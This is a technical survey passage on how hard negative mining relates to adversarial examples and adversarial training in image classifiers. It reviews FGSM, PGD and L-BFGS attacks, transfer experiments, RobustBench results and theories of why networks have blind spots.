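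The left side is the highest total loss that an attacker can cause by moving the training points, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a regularizer. A perturbation of length 1 can raise an example's hinge loss by at most $\|w\|$. It raises the loss by the full $\|w\|$ on any example that is already misclassified, and non-separable data always contain one. The attacker can therefore do the most damage by using the whole perturbation budget $c$ on that example, which adds $c\|w\|$ to the total loss. If perturbations are measured in the $L_\infty$ norm instead of by Euclidean length, the sum of the absolute weights replaces $\|w\|$ on the right. Support vector machines usually penalise $\|w\|^2$, but this gives the same classifiers for a suitably adjusted $c$.

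The attacker in this theorem is much weaker than the usual one, because all the training points share the budget $c$. With 10,000 images, $c = 1$ allows an average shift of only 0.0001 per image, while moving every image by 0.1 requires a total budget of 1,000. Adversarial training gives each image its own budget $\epsilon$, so the attack can raise the loss on every image by as much as $\epsilon\|w\|$. Xu and colleagues note that a regularizer strong enough to cover separate budgets may need a coefficient $n$ times larger, where $n$ is the number of training points, and they regard this as overly conservative. They suggest that the shared budget explains why regularized classifiers cope well with noise.

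The distances are also measured in the space of features that the classifier receives. In the detectors of the 2000s, those features described edges, whereas an attacker changes pixels.

### What changes in a deep network

A deep network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Training on the cache finds weights that small changes can't improve, but different starting weights lead to different networks. Mining therefore has no single "classifier trained on everything" to reproduce, and passing the check in step 2 no longer shows that the full objective is at its minimum.

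The usual loss for networks also never reaches zero. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, an example with a margin $m$ of 6 still has a loss of 0.0025, so dropping easy examples moves the optimum. For the four points on the line, with no constant term in the model, training with the hinge loss gives a weight of 2 whether it uses all four points or only the one at −0.5. With the logistic loss and the same $C$, the weight is 2.32 using all four points and 1.57 using only that one.

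This difference can vanish if training continues long enough without a regularizer. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied every method that gives each example a weight and updates the weights during training, including methods that put more weight on high losses. For linear models with more inputs than examples, trained with the logistic loss, reweighted and plain training end at the same maximum-margin classifier if the example weights settle at positive values. Roughly, this is because multiplying $e^{-m}$ by 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin $m$ by log 10, or about 2.3. Without a regularizer, the margins grow without limit, so a fixed shift of 2.3 becomes negligible.

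For very wide networks trained with a squared loss, Zhai and colleagues proved that the outputs of reweighted and plain training approach each other at any input of limited length. These inputs include ones an attacker has altered, so in this setting reweighting can't make a network more robust. But the proof assumes that the network is so wide that its features barely change during training, and that training never stops early. A regularizer can make the example weights matter, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The theorems don't cover methods that keep setting some weights to zero, such as OHEM.

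In ordinary networks, features change with every update, so an easy example can soon become hard. The cache algorithm finds such examples by searching the whole dataset each round, a slow step that OHEM was designed to avoid.

When features change during training, a large margin also no longer guarantees robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analysed two-layer networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values by zero. Their training points have $d$ inputs and length $\sqrt d$, and are nearly at right angles to each other. A robust network exists for such data, in that changing its answer on any training point takes a perturbation of roughly a quarter of the point's length. But if training in very small steps with the logistic loss fits the data, it converges towards a non-robust network that satisfies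 the first-order conditions for maximum margin. A network has maximum margin when its smallest score on the training points is as large as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

Vardi and colleagues proved that, for every such solution, a single perturbation changes the network's answer on all the training points when added to negatives and subtracted from positives. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so an attacker can compute its direction from the data without seeing the network. If the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$ and the points stay close enough to orthogonal, the perturbation's length stays bounded while the length of the inputs grows.

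The theorem applies only to datasets of at most about $d$ examples, or fewer if the examples are further from orthogonal to each other. An extension allows any number of examples as long as few of them lie exactly on the margin, and in experiments the same perturbation also worked on much larger datasets. In this setting, a network that has reached maximum margin is still easy to attack, which weakens the case that mining could protect a network by bringing it closer to maximum margin.

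### Training on the worst fraction

The cache algorithm decides which examples to process, but it leaves the objective alone. Many later methods keep extra emphasis on high-loss examples throughout training, and this changes what they minimise. The simplest case is the average of the $k$ largest losses, which Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, rewrote as

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{[i]} \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\;\ell_i-\lambda)\Big\}$$

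where $\ell_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest loss. With $k = n$ this is the ordinary average, and with $k = 1$ it is the single largest loss. The threshold $\lambda$ settles at about the $k$-th largest loss, and examples below it add nothing to the sum. Easy examples thus regain the zero loss that they had under the hinge loss, but the objective is no longer the average over the data.

On artificial datasets of 200 points, Fan and colleagues found that minimizing the average loss sacrificed small clusters to fit the majority, while minimizing the maximum loss fitted outliers. Averaging the 10 largest losses ($k = 10$) gave boundaries closer to the best possible one. For the hinge loss with unlimited data, they also derived a safe lower limit for the fraction $k/n$, which is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. If that classifier would still get 5% of examples wrong, for instance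 because of wrong labels, training should use more than the worst 10% of examples.

Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, describe the same objective as a game. An opponent distributes a total weight of 1 over the training examples to maximise the weighted loss, with at most $1/k$ on any one example, while the learner tries to minimise it. Their algorithm gradually learns to sample the high-loss examples. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses it for comparison. Guarantees that training reaches the best model weights require a convex loss or a training procedure that can solve each weighted problem almost perfectly.

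Selecting hard examples within random batches emphasises them more smoothly. Kawaguchi and Lu (2019), in *Ordered SGD*, proved that training on the $q$ highest losses in each batch minimises a sum of losses weighted by rank. If each batch has two examples and only the harder one is used, the hardest example in a large dataset gets twice the average weight, the middle one gets the average, and the easiest gets almost none. Their convergence proof does not cover ReLU networks.

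Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020) proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* that, for sufficiently large ReLU networks, training with their sampling method reaches a point where the gradient of a reweighted objective is close to zero. They sample each example with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the example's last recorded loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly sampling favors high-loss examples. This objective differs from the one used when training on everything, so the proof doesn't show that mining is equivalent to training on everything.

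The worst-fraction objective resembles the goal of adversarial training, since both minimise a maximum:

$$\text{worst fraction:}\;\max_{q}\sum_i q_i\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \qquad\quad \text{worst case in a ball:}\;\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

On the left, the opponent chooses weights $q_i$ between 0 and $1/k$ that add up to 1. On the right, it moves each example within its own ball. For images A and B of the face detector with 10,000 inputs, the worst half of the data is B alone, with a loss of 0.97. Moving each image to the worst point in its ball gives losses of 2.13 and 5.50, which average 3.8.

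Training can also lower the worst-fraction loss without making the model more robust. If a linear classifier gets every training example right, doubling its weights lowers even the largest loss but doesn't move the decision boundary, as with the face detector.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, draw the same distinction between protection against reweighted data and protection against adversarial examples. They prove that if the loss simply counts errors, the worst-case reweighting ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rate, as long as the reweighted error stays below 100%. The worst-case reweighting can only move weight onto the mistakes, so only their number matters. A model with 2% errors has 20% errors on its worst tenth of the data, and a model with 3% has 30%. Two models with 2% errors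 have the same worst-case error, even if an attack fools one of them far more often.

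## The first experiments that linked mining to adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues compared their search to mining because they wanted better training data as well as a way to expose mistakes. Researchers already trained image classifiers on shifted and distorted copies of each image. Szegedy and colleagues considered this inefficient because the copies are highly correlated and their distribution stays the same as the network learns. They wanted distortions that target the current network's weaknesses, and found them for every image and network they tried.

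### The smallest change that yields a chosen label

The search starts with an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looks for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \;\text{ and }\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black and white. Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a term in the objective:

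$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + L(x+r,\,l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

$L$ is the loss the network would have if $l$ were the correct label, so lowering it moves the answer towards $l$. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the procedure penalizes changes to the image. A high $c$ keeps the change small but may leave the answer as it was, while a low $c$ flips the answer with a larger change than necessary, so the procedure searches over $c$ for the smallest change that still produces $l$. For each value of $c$ it uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps every variable within fixed limits. This would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but with a network it finds only an approximation, so an even smaller change may exist.

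This older attack looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the network give a chosen answer, whereas FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change and try to maximize the loss.

On AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, the average change for 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Szegedy and colleagues measured most of their results on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, classified every training image correctly and got 1.64% of the test images wrong. Yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image.

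After training, mining the training set for misclassified examples would have found none, although an adversarial example lay close to each image. Ranking the images by margin would still have identified the least certain ones, but it would not have shown how close any of them was to an error.

Stronger regularization moved the boundary further away but also raised the test error. Among three linear classifiers, the one with the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) needed an average change of 0.062 and had a test error of 7.4%. The one with the strongest needed 0.14 and had a test error of 20%.

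### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were accidents of a particular training run, in which case other networks would classify them correctly. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each half separately. They then perturbed test images to fool one network and tested them on a network trained on the other half. They repeated the test after enlarging each perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel.

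| Test images perturbed against | Shown to | Error, smallest perturbations | Error, stretched to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 network, first half | 100-100-10 network, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100-10 network, second half | 100-100-10 network, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| Larger network, first half | 100-100-10 network, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| No network (random noise of similar size) | All three networks | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

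The three networks misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of unaltered test images, so noise had almost no effect. The smallest perturbations roughly tripled or quadrupled the other network's error, but it still classified more than 90% of the perturbed images correctly. This is probably because such a perturbation is just large enough to cross its own network's decision boundary, and the other network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Enlarging the perturbation moves the image well past both boundaries.

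Mined errors behaved differently in the face detectors of the 1990s. Rowley and colleagues removed most false alarms by accepting only detections on which two networks agreed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a similar defence in 2014 with twelve networks trained from different random starting points. They altered images by up to 0.25 per pixel to fool just one of the networks, and the combined answer of all twelve was still wrong on 87.9% of them. Combining independent networks can remove many natural errors, but it gave little protection against adversarial changes of that size.

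### Why the search resembled mining

Szegedy and colleagues describe mining as finding the training examples that the model gets badly wrong, then training again with more emphasis on them. Their optimization can similarly find such errors on inputs outside the dataset, and those inputs can then be fed back into training. They call the altered images "adversarial negatives" in their closing discussion.

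"Intriguing properties of neural networks" cites the 2008 part-model paper by Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan for hard negative mining. The 2008 paper also contains an early form of the guarantee for the cache algorithm, but that guarantee doesn't apply to the search for adversarial examples because it requires a finite dataset and a convex loss.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried the second step. They trained a 100-100-10 network on the MNIST images together with a pool of adversarial examples, and continually replaced a random part of the pool with examples made against the current network. Test error fell below 1.2%. A network of this size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

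On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the gain over weight decay is about 40 fewer errors, and the gain over dropout is about 10. The first gain is probably real, but the second is small enough to be due to chance. The more serious limitation is that both gains were measured on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues did not report whether new attacks on the retrained network needed larger perturbations. The experiment therefore shows that training on adversarial examples can improve generalization, but leaves open whether it removes blind spots.

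The improvement also depended on perturbing the outputs of each layer, a step that has no counterpart in mining. Adversarial images alone did not help. Szegedy and colleagues kept a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer and used it to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input. Goodfellow and colleagues later found no consistent advantage in perturbing hidden layers and concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input. In networks whose hidden units have no upper limit, training made the hidden values very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

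### Training with FGSM, and the random-noise control

L-BFGS was too slow for large experiments because it solves an optimization problem for every image. FGSM needs only one additional gradient, which let Goodfellow and colleagues make new adversarial examples at every update. They minimized an equal mixture of two losses:

$$\tfrac12\,L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,L\big(\theta,\;x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big)$$

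Goodfellow and colleagues used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training lowered its test error on clean MNIST images from 0.94% to 0.84%. They then enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600, and stopped training when the error on adversarial validation images, rather than clean ones, levelled off. Five runs averaged 0.782%, the best result reported for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although an earlier method had reached a statistically indistinguishable 0.79%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%.

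They also measured the error on new adversarial examples, which the 2013 experiment had not done. For comparison, they trained networks on images with random noise added, using the same limit per pixel, $\epsilon = 0.25$. In one case the noise moved every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$, and in the other it moved each pixel by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

| Training | Error on new FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
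|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, full $\pm\epsilon$ per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, any amount up to $\epsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The control images were perturbed within the same budget as the adversarial ones, so the benefit must come from the choice of alteration rather than from training on altered images as such. Random changes mostly cancel out in the network's weighted sums, and sometimes they make an image easier to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described adversarial training as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs", which considers only the noisy points that strongly resist classification.

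The fall to 17.9% shows resistance only to FGSM, the one-step attack used in both training and testing. Later work found that training can make a network resistant to FGSM but leave it vulnerable to stronger attacks. FGSM examples made against the ordinary network fooled the retrained one only 19.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the gain went beyond memorizing specific images. FGSM examples made against the retrained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

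### How far the analogy holds

Hard negative mining searches a finite list of examples. Rowley and colleagues had 146 million windows, and a computer can score every one. The search for adversarial examples covers a continuous set of allowed changes to an image, and even a coarse version of that set is far too large to list. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit could only go down, stay the same or go up, there would be about $10^{374}$ versions of a single image.

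An intermediate approach is to generate many altered images and then check which ones fool the model. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, discuss it alongside the mining of "naturally occurring" hard examples and optimized attacks. They made one million new digits with small random shifts, rotations and similar distortions, and tested them on three versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. Only about 2.2% fooled the networks, and they judged that guessing and checking can take too much computation to be practical. But one hard example in 45 is a high rate by the standards of detection, where Rowley and colleagues kept one window in 18,000. Guessing can find mistakes under natural-looking distortions, but it works far less well for small changes to individual pixels.

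Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise without selecting the hardest noisy copies, so their control did not literally test mining among noisy inputs. Such a test would probably have found much weaker examples than the attack does, judging by the linear face detector with 10,000 inputs. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.05 at random shifts the detector's score by about 0.05, and the shifts follow a bell curve. The hardest of a million random copies would lower the score by about 0.24, whereas the attack lowers it by 5. Ranking more copies barely helps, because the largest shift grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. The attack is stronger because it uses the gradient to choose which way to move each pixel.

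On the other hand, OHEM's ranking is certain to find the hardest regions in its two images (apart from the overlapping ones it discards on purpose), while a gradient attack on a deep network may miss the worst perturbation allowed. If a complete search of a dataset finds no errors, the detector makes none on that dataset, but a network that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

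Mining uses examples that an annotator has labelled, whereas adversarial training gives an altered image the label of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning, with the human labeller replaced by a rule that copies labels from nearby points. Sung had earlier interpreted mining as an approximation to active learning, but his learner chose among examples whose labels were already known.

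Copying labels is safe only if the budget is small enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the original and attacked versions of those images, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, so more than a quarter of the model's apparent failures were images that no longer clearly showed their labelled object. The study was small, but it suggests that copied labels, like overlooked faces in detection, put a disproportionate share of wrong labels among the hardest examples.

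Hard negative mining can run out of hard examples. Sung and Poggio's finished detector made no mistakes on its training patterns, and the cache algorithm stops once the cache holds every hard example. An attacker can always compute new perturbations, because each update to the weights changes which ones do damage. The damage can still shrink, however. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily, and that larger networks fit these images better.

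Hard negative mining and adversarial training both remove errors around the training data but leave many elsewhere. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes robust overfitting as a known weakness of adversarial training. When this happens, robust accuracy on test images falls during training even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy is stable. Mining has a similar limit, although it searches a finite list of examples rather than a continuous region. Rowley's single network still produced hundreds of false alarms on new pictures after mining.

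**What the model learns.** For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out adversarial training exactly. If an example has margin $m$, its worst-case loss within the budget is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the face detector, doubling all the weights lowered image A's ordinary loss without moving the decision boundary, and mining rewards that change too for any example that is already on the right side. The worst-case loss instead rises from 2.13 to 4.02. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that raise the margin relative to $\|w\|_1$, which makes the image harder to attack.

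The subtracted term resembles a regularizer, but it sits inside the loss, so its effect fades for examples whose margin is large enough to withstand the attack. An ordinary penalty on $\|w\|_1$ never fades. Maxout networks trained well with a budget of 0.25, but a penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left them stuck at more than 5% training error.

Adversarial training can also require more than a model can learn. Mądry and colleagues found that very small convolutional networks learned to classify MNIST accurately with ordinary training, but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Unlike mining, which requires correct answers only at the points in the dataset, adversarial training requires them throughout a box around each point, and the boundary that achieves this can be much more complicated.

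Of the five comparisons, the two procedures differ most clearly in their search method and objective. Both repeatedly find what the current model gets wrong and train on it. Mining is therefore a good description of how adversarial training proceeds, but this similarity is poor evidence that mining itself would produce a robust network.

### From FGSM to PGD

Mądry and colleagues showed in 2017 why one-step training was not enough. At small perturbation budgets, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD. At large budgets, FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations, which the network can learn to recognize. The network then classifies FGSM examples correctly but has no resistance to PGD, and its accuracy on clean images drops.

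They therefore put PGD inside the training loop. Danskin's theorem supports this approach. For smooth functions, it implies that the trainer can lower the worst-case loss by finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed and taking an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the experiments. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the resulting network classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM and 89.3% under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts. An ordinary network of the same design classified 6.4% correctly under FGSM.

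One-step training remains attractive because it needs several times less computation than multi-step training, and researchers are still working to stabilize it. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which clean accuracy stays high while robust accuracy drops to almost nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an example on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, a network trained with FGSM kept 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that public leaderboards use. With a budget of 12/255, clean accuracy was 80.23% and robust accuracy was 0.00%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that still collapsed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy at 8/255 was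 50.45% with a small network. Only multi-step training did better in the same comparison.

### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

Huang and colleagues point out that every competitive model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, relies on adversarial training. The leaderboard excludes defences that depend on randomness or on extra optimization when the model is in use, because adaptive attacks have often broken such defences.

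The usual recipe keeps the loop of 2017, with 10 PGD steps per image, and makes two additions. The first is TRADES, a loss that combines the error on clean images with a penalty for changing the answer when the image is perturbed. The second is a very large number of synthetic training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

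| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, first on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last row is the highest robust accuracy reported for this task in 2025 or 2026 that no stronger attack has since lowered. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, obtained it with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Convolutional networks had led until then. Bunzel gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for a different model, described as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench now lists that model at 73.10% because a stronger attack made it misclassify more images. Stronger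 attacks could still lower the other figures too. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with a smaller transformer by also training it to match the internal features of a diffusion model.

These numbers may not be able to rise much further. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people average about 90% accuracy on the attacked images, close to the limit their scaling law predicts for networks. Excluding the 727 images they judged invalid raises their model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 79.5%.

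Wu and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic images in training while keeping the attack the same. With real images only, a transformer reached 56.85% robust accuracy under PGD with 40 steps. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. The synthetic images are unperturbed pictures of ordinary objects, and the attack alters them during training as it does the real ones. The success of adversarial training therefore depends heavily on how many different images the attack starts from, as well as on the search around each one.

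## How much of a network's blind spots ordinary data can reveal

Hard negative mining can correct only the mistakes that turn up in its pool of examples. A large enough search will find a network's blind spots if ordinary inputs often fall into them, but if they almost never do, mining has no examples to train on. How often ordinary inputs fall into blind spots depends on what blind spots are, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

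### Three explanations of blind spots

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples form "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are dense, like the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, yet a number drawn at random is practically never a fraction. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set yet have an adversarial example next to almost every test image. They offered the idea only as a possibility and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. If they were right, mining ordinary data would find almost none of these pockets, and correcting one would not correct its neighbours.

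Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea of scattered pockets of errors a year later. When they moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes, which points to a broad region of errors. In their view, networks respond almost linearly to their inputs because designers choose units that make training easy, and many small changes that push the output the same way add up. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so they share mistakes, which scattered pockets can't easily explain.

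In one experiment, researchers made adversarial examples against a maxout network and tested them on two shallow models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored centre and is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%.

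The linear account is false if taken literally. A ReLU network's output consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined those pieces along lines through an image. An image and its FGSM example lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction was significantly less linear than a random one. But an output made of many short linear pieces can still rise at a nearly steady rate, so the account may hold as an approximation. It is the most promising of the three accounts for mining, because if the same few directions matter for many images, a hard example that corrects the weights along one of them could protect images that mining never selected.

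Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the data. They call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after an attack within the budget:

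$$\text{useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\quad \text{robustly useful:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature can help a network predict labels on ordinary data but become misleading under small adversarial changes to the input. Training on ordinary loss rewards only usefulness on ordinary data, so a network learns these fragile features as readily as robust ones.

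A two-measurement example shows what this could mean for mining. Suppose the class label $y$ is $\pm 1$. The first measurement varies around $y$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second varies independently around $0.1y$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class much better, although its averages for the two classes are only 0.2 apart. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean for $y = 1$ divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40.

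| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when an attacker can move each point by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both measurements | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Uses only the first | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The vulnerable classifier is the best possible one on unaltered data, so more data of the same kind would not make it robust. Ilyas and colleagues prove a more general version for two Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions. In their setting, the true data distribution alone determines how vulnerable the classifier is after ordinary training.

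Suppose training starts with the classifier that uses only the first measurement, and mining collects its errors. The second, fragile measurement points to the right class in 97.7% of these errors, so emphasising these errors makes the classifier rely on it more. Natural hard examples can therefore make a model both more accurate and easier to attack. This conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that hard examples carry only fragile features.

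Ilyas and colleagues also showed that real photographs contain such features. They picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly the whole dataset then looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same method gave 87.9% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

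A little of this accuracy may have come from robust features, which the perturbations can also shift slightly towards the target. A second version ruled this out by always perturbing images of a given class towards the same wrong class, so that a network relying on the visible content would misclassify real images. The new networks still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

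In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they used the features of an ordinary network instead, the resulting network had almost no robust accuracy. Training data can therefore greatly affect robustness, but this experiment changed the images themselves, whereas mining leaves their fragile patterns in place.

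Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came to a similar view by tracking a network's class scores as an image moves along a fixed direction. One pattern, which they call "stray gashes", made the network classify birds as frogs whether they added it to CIFAR-10 images or subtracted it. The score changed in much the same way whatever else the image showed. They conclude that networks are most vulnerable along the directions they use to classify, so suppressing those directions also lowers accuracy. If so, mining that lowers the error rate need not remove them.

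Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that don't transfer between networks and can't be used to train a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to a network's particular weights. Retraining for any reason might remove a bug, but the network will probably relearn a fragile feature as long as it helps predict the label.

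### Errors too rare to sample

It is hard to measure how rare errors are on photographs, because researchers can't draw unlimited new ones whose labels are known for certain. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) instead uses points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere a point lies on. Every point on a sphere is equally likely to be drawn, and its label is always known.

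"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, to classify which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack still found errors close to ordinary points, even though each step moved the point back onto its own sphere so that the attack could reach only valid inputs with an unchanged label. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

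Mining those 20 million points would have added nothing to the training set. If a search of $N$ independent examples finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/N$, here 3 in 20 million. This bound doesn't usefully limit how close the errors are to ordinary examples, because in many dimensions a tiny set can lie near almost every point. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is close to most points on the sphere.

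Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

whatever the model and wherever its errors lie. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling it to 0.21 means cutting errors from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and all of them came close to this limit. On this task, a method that lowers the error rate does push errors away, but very slowly.

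A simpler network had flaws that caused no errors in the sample. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. It learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but more than 300 of its coefficients were outside that range. Though the errors in the coefficients cancel out for a typical point, an attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point along the axes where the coefficients are most wrong. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

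The result for spheres need not hold for real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the data and is an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real convolutional network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was 1.3. The network's error rate therefore did not force its errors to be so close, and a network could become much more robust on MNIST without making fewer ordinary mistakes. Dimension also matters, since the attack eventually found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions.

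The misclassified points on the spheres are valid inputs, so a larger or luckier sample could contain them. Many adversarial images, however, fall outside the thin region that natural images occupy in the space of all pixel combinations, so they are not valid inputs. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that an attacker has many directions leading out of such a thin region.

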